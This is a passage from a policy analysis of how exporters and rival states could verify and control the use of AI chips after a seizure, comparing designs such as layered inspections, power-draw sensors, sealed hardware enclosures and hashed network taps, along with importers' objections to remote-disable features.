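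Koopmanschap and Barten treat a complete shutdown as the reliable last resort, because an operator can cut the power to every chip in a building from one place. They deliberately leave out questions of sovereignty, which are decisive in a seizure because the state then controls the power switch. Barnett describes a similar last resort, in which states disconnect their chips and let inspectors from rival states confirm that they are off. This could reassure a rival during a crisis, but it too requires the host to cooperate and to give up all the income from its chips.

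The exporter can then act only from outside the data center, by stopping chip sales, imposing sanctions or, in an extreme case, attacking the site. To attack, it needs to know where the chips are, and they may not stay in one place. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. A state that seized 50,000 chips could spread them over ten buildings of 5,000 chips, each below that limit. Each building would be too small for the largest training runs, unless the state could link them over a network.

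### Designs for rival states

Several research groups have examined how rival states could check each other's use of AI chips. They mostly consider an agreement binding both the United States and China, rather than an export license, which binds only the buyer. Their designs are still relevant because they assume that the chips' owner is a state with its own laboratories and spies.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes six layers of checks that are largely independent of one another:

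- security features built into the chips
- taps on the network between chips
- sensors that measure, for example, power use
- programs for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- each state's own intelligence work

A cheating state has to get past every layer of verification. If inspections and sensors had a 26 percent chance of exposing a violation, network taps 40 percent and whistleblowers 20 percent, the chance that at least one would expose it would be about 64 percent (1 − 0.74 × 0.6 × 0.8). The paper predicts that states will be able to circumvent the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress, but the layers that rely on people could start with little preparation.

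Mauricio Baker, the paper's lead author, has since helped to test part of the sensor layer. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much hidden computing a record of power use fails to rule out, as a share of the capacity that the operator declares. In the worst case, measurements on Nvidia's A100 chips gave a share of 1.16, so the power record could not rule out hidden work larger than the site's entire declared capacity. An operator that carefully matched its energy use to the declared work could hide at least 0.41, or 4,100 chips at a site with 10,000. The share fell to 0.059, or 590 chips, under the tightest restrictions on the operator, which included letting the verifier rerun the declared work under conditions it had observed. The sensors are therefore useful mainly when the verifier can also rerun the work, and the host has to allow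 both.

The layers that rely on people face a different obstacle in a hostile state, which can punish anyone who talks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty led by the United States and China, notes that nuclear safeguards don't protect informants from their own government. It adds whistleblower protections and a right to asylum. Asylum is more dependable against a hostile host because another country grants it, but the informant has to get out first. The draft also lets each member request an inspection of any location in another member's territory. This makes a refusal easier to condemn, but the host can still keep inspectors out.

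Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, start from pessimistic assumptions, including that armed forces will use AI for secret work and that treaties may have to cover that work. Their scheme would put simple, single-purpose verification hardware in data centers and use a separate "mutually verified" data center to check the evidence without revealing secrets to either side. They think a few years of serious effort could make rules on data center computing verifiable, though such rules are not verifiable today. The separate data center must be somewhere neither side can seize it, and they discuss a neutral location.

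They are less hopeful about chips that one state hands to another. They think sharing AI chips is possible today if the sending state considers the risk of misuse tolerable, and they expect better technology to improve this only slightly over the next few years. An export to a potential adversary is a transfer of this kind, so their conclusion suggests that the exporter should decide, before shipping the chips, how much misuse it could tolerate.

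Aarne and Petrie apply flexHEG, the sealed enclosure with a guarantee processor, to the same problem. They distinguish devices that only report what a chip does from devices that enforce rules. A state can stop the reports at any time, and other states then have to respond with some punishment. With devices that enforce rules, no single state could change what the chips allow, because an update would need signatures from most or all member states. But Aarne and Petrie don't expect early enclosures to withstand an owner with unrestricted access, so they add random inspections. If the host state expels the inspectors, the enclosure is the only protection left.

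They also consider who could build such a device when neither side trusts the other's factories. Each bloc could supply its own guarantee processor, and the device would lock if the two disagreed. Each could also supply one of two nested enclosures. To catch sabotage in production, inspectors would examine one finished device in a thousand. If 1,000 devices were compromised, this sample would have about a 63 percent chance of including at least one.

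Aarne and Petrie think that two rivals may be safer with reports than with enforced rules. If one side stops reporting, the other can drop its own limits the same day. With enforced rules, one side may secretly learn to break them, leaving the other bound until it works out how to do the same. This argument doesn't apply to export controls, because the exporter has accepted no limits on its own chips that it could drop in response. It gains more from rules that the importer can't switch off than from reports.

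### Monitors that neither side has to trust

Cankaya's proposal avoids the search for a chip that both sides trust. It relies on redundant monitors under guard, and most of the equipment could be added to existing data centers. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, give a detailed design for the part that records traffic:

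1. A device on every cable between the data center and the outside world computes a short fingerprint, or hash, of whatever passes through.
2. The verifier receives only the hashes. The operator gets a copy of the same signal through a simple optical splitter, so it can check that nothing else is leaving.
3. The operator stores the original data.
4. Later, the verifier picks hashes at random, and the operator has to produce the data behind them in a secure facility.

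In Cankaya's wider system, computers supplied by each side rerun the work and compare the results. To cheat, a state would have to get false results past the other side's computers as well as control its own. According to Cankaya and colleagues, 3,200 random checks have a 96 percent chance of exposing an operator that misreports one record in a thousand, regardless of how much traffic there is. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

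The taps are meant to stop the results of a hidden training run from leaving the building unnoticed, but they don't prevent the run itself. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* takes a related approach. It measures how well a permitted computation predicts the outgoing data, because whatever the computation can't predict could contain hidden results. Both designs fail if someone can run an extra cable through the wall or walk out with a disk. Cankaya therefore assumes continuous physical monitoring by cameras, sensors or even vetted guards, and treats secret data centers as a separate, mainly political problem.

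A host state that evicts the guards can pull out the taps and connect its own cables. The verifier would know within minutes, because the hashes would stop, but the chips would keep working.

| Design | What the host has to allow | What is left after an open breach |
|---|---|---|
| *Verifying International Agreements on AI* | Taps and sensors in its data centers; interviews; staff who can report without punishment | Foreign intelligence work and informants who get out |
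| Harack and colleagues | Verification hardware in its data centers; a shared data center for checking evidence | The shared data center, if it is on neutral ground |
| Aarne and Petrie, reports only | Sealed devices on its chips; a chip registry; random inspections | A warning when the reports stop |
| Aarne and Petrie, enforced rules or licenses | The same, plus limits that it can't remove alone | Limits on the chips until the state defeats the enclosures |
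| Cankaya | Taps on every outside cable; stored records; guards or cameras on site | A warning when the hashes stop |

### The importer's objection

Importers have the most reason to fear the features that would still work after a seizure. If the United States can withhold a license from a hostile government, it can also withhold one from a friendly government during a trade dispute. Even a buyer that never intends to cheat would give a foreign government leverage over its hospitals, banks and armed forces if they came to depend on those chips.

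Governments already act on this fear. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor security risks" in the H20 chip. CSIS reports that the regulator cited claims by US experts that such chips could be tracked or disabled remotely. Nvidia denied that the chip had a backdoor. American allies have similar worries about weapons. Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered or backed away from buying the F-35 fighter jet, partly because they worry that the US could control the jet through its software.

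CSIS also cites the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption device backed by the National Security Agency that gave the US government access to the keys. European and Asian companies responded by advertising alternatives without such access. CSIS says suppliers in countries such as France, the Netherlands and Israel could now do the same with AI chips, even if their products were no better. This threat to the exporter is probably slower than CSIS implies, because those suppliers would first need a chip that can compete with Nvidia's. China has a stronger incentive to build its own chips and is already doing so.

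Inspections raise a milder version of the same objection, because an inspector may see trade or military secrets. The American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s for this reason, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Hashes and neutral data centers are largely meant to protect such secrets, but they do little about the fear of being cut off.

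Aarne and Petrie suggest two ways to reduce that fear. The chips could always allow some minimum of computing, such as work on small clusters or with models the members have already approved as safe. Licenses could also come from any one of several major states, so that all of them would have to agree before anyone could disable a chip. An importer would be much safer, because a quarrel with Washington alone wouldn't shut down its data centers. But the exporter could no longer act alone, and if China were one of the licensing states, it could keep renewing licenses for any data center it had seized.
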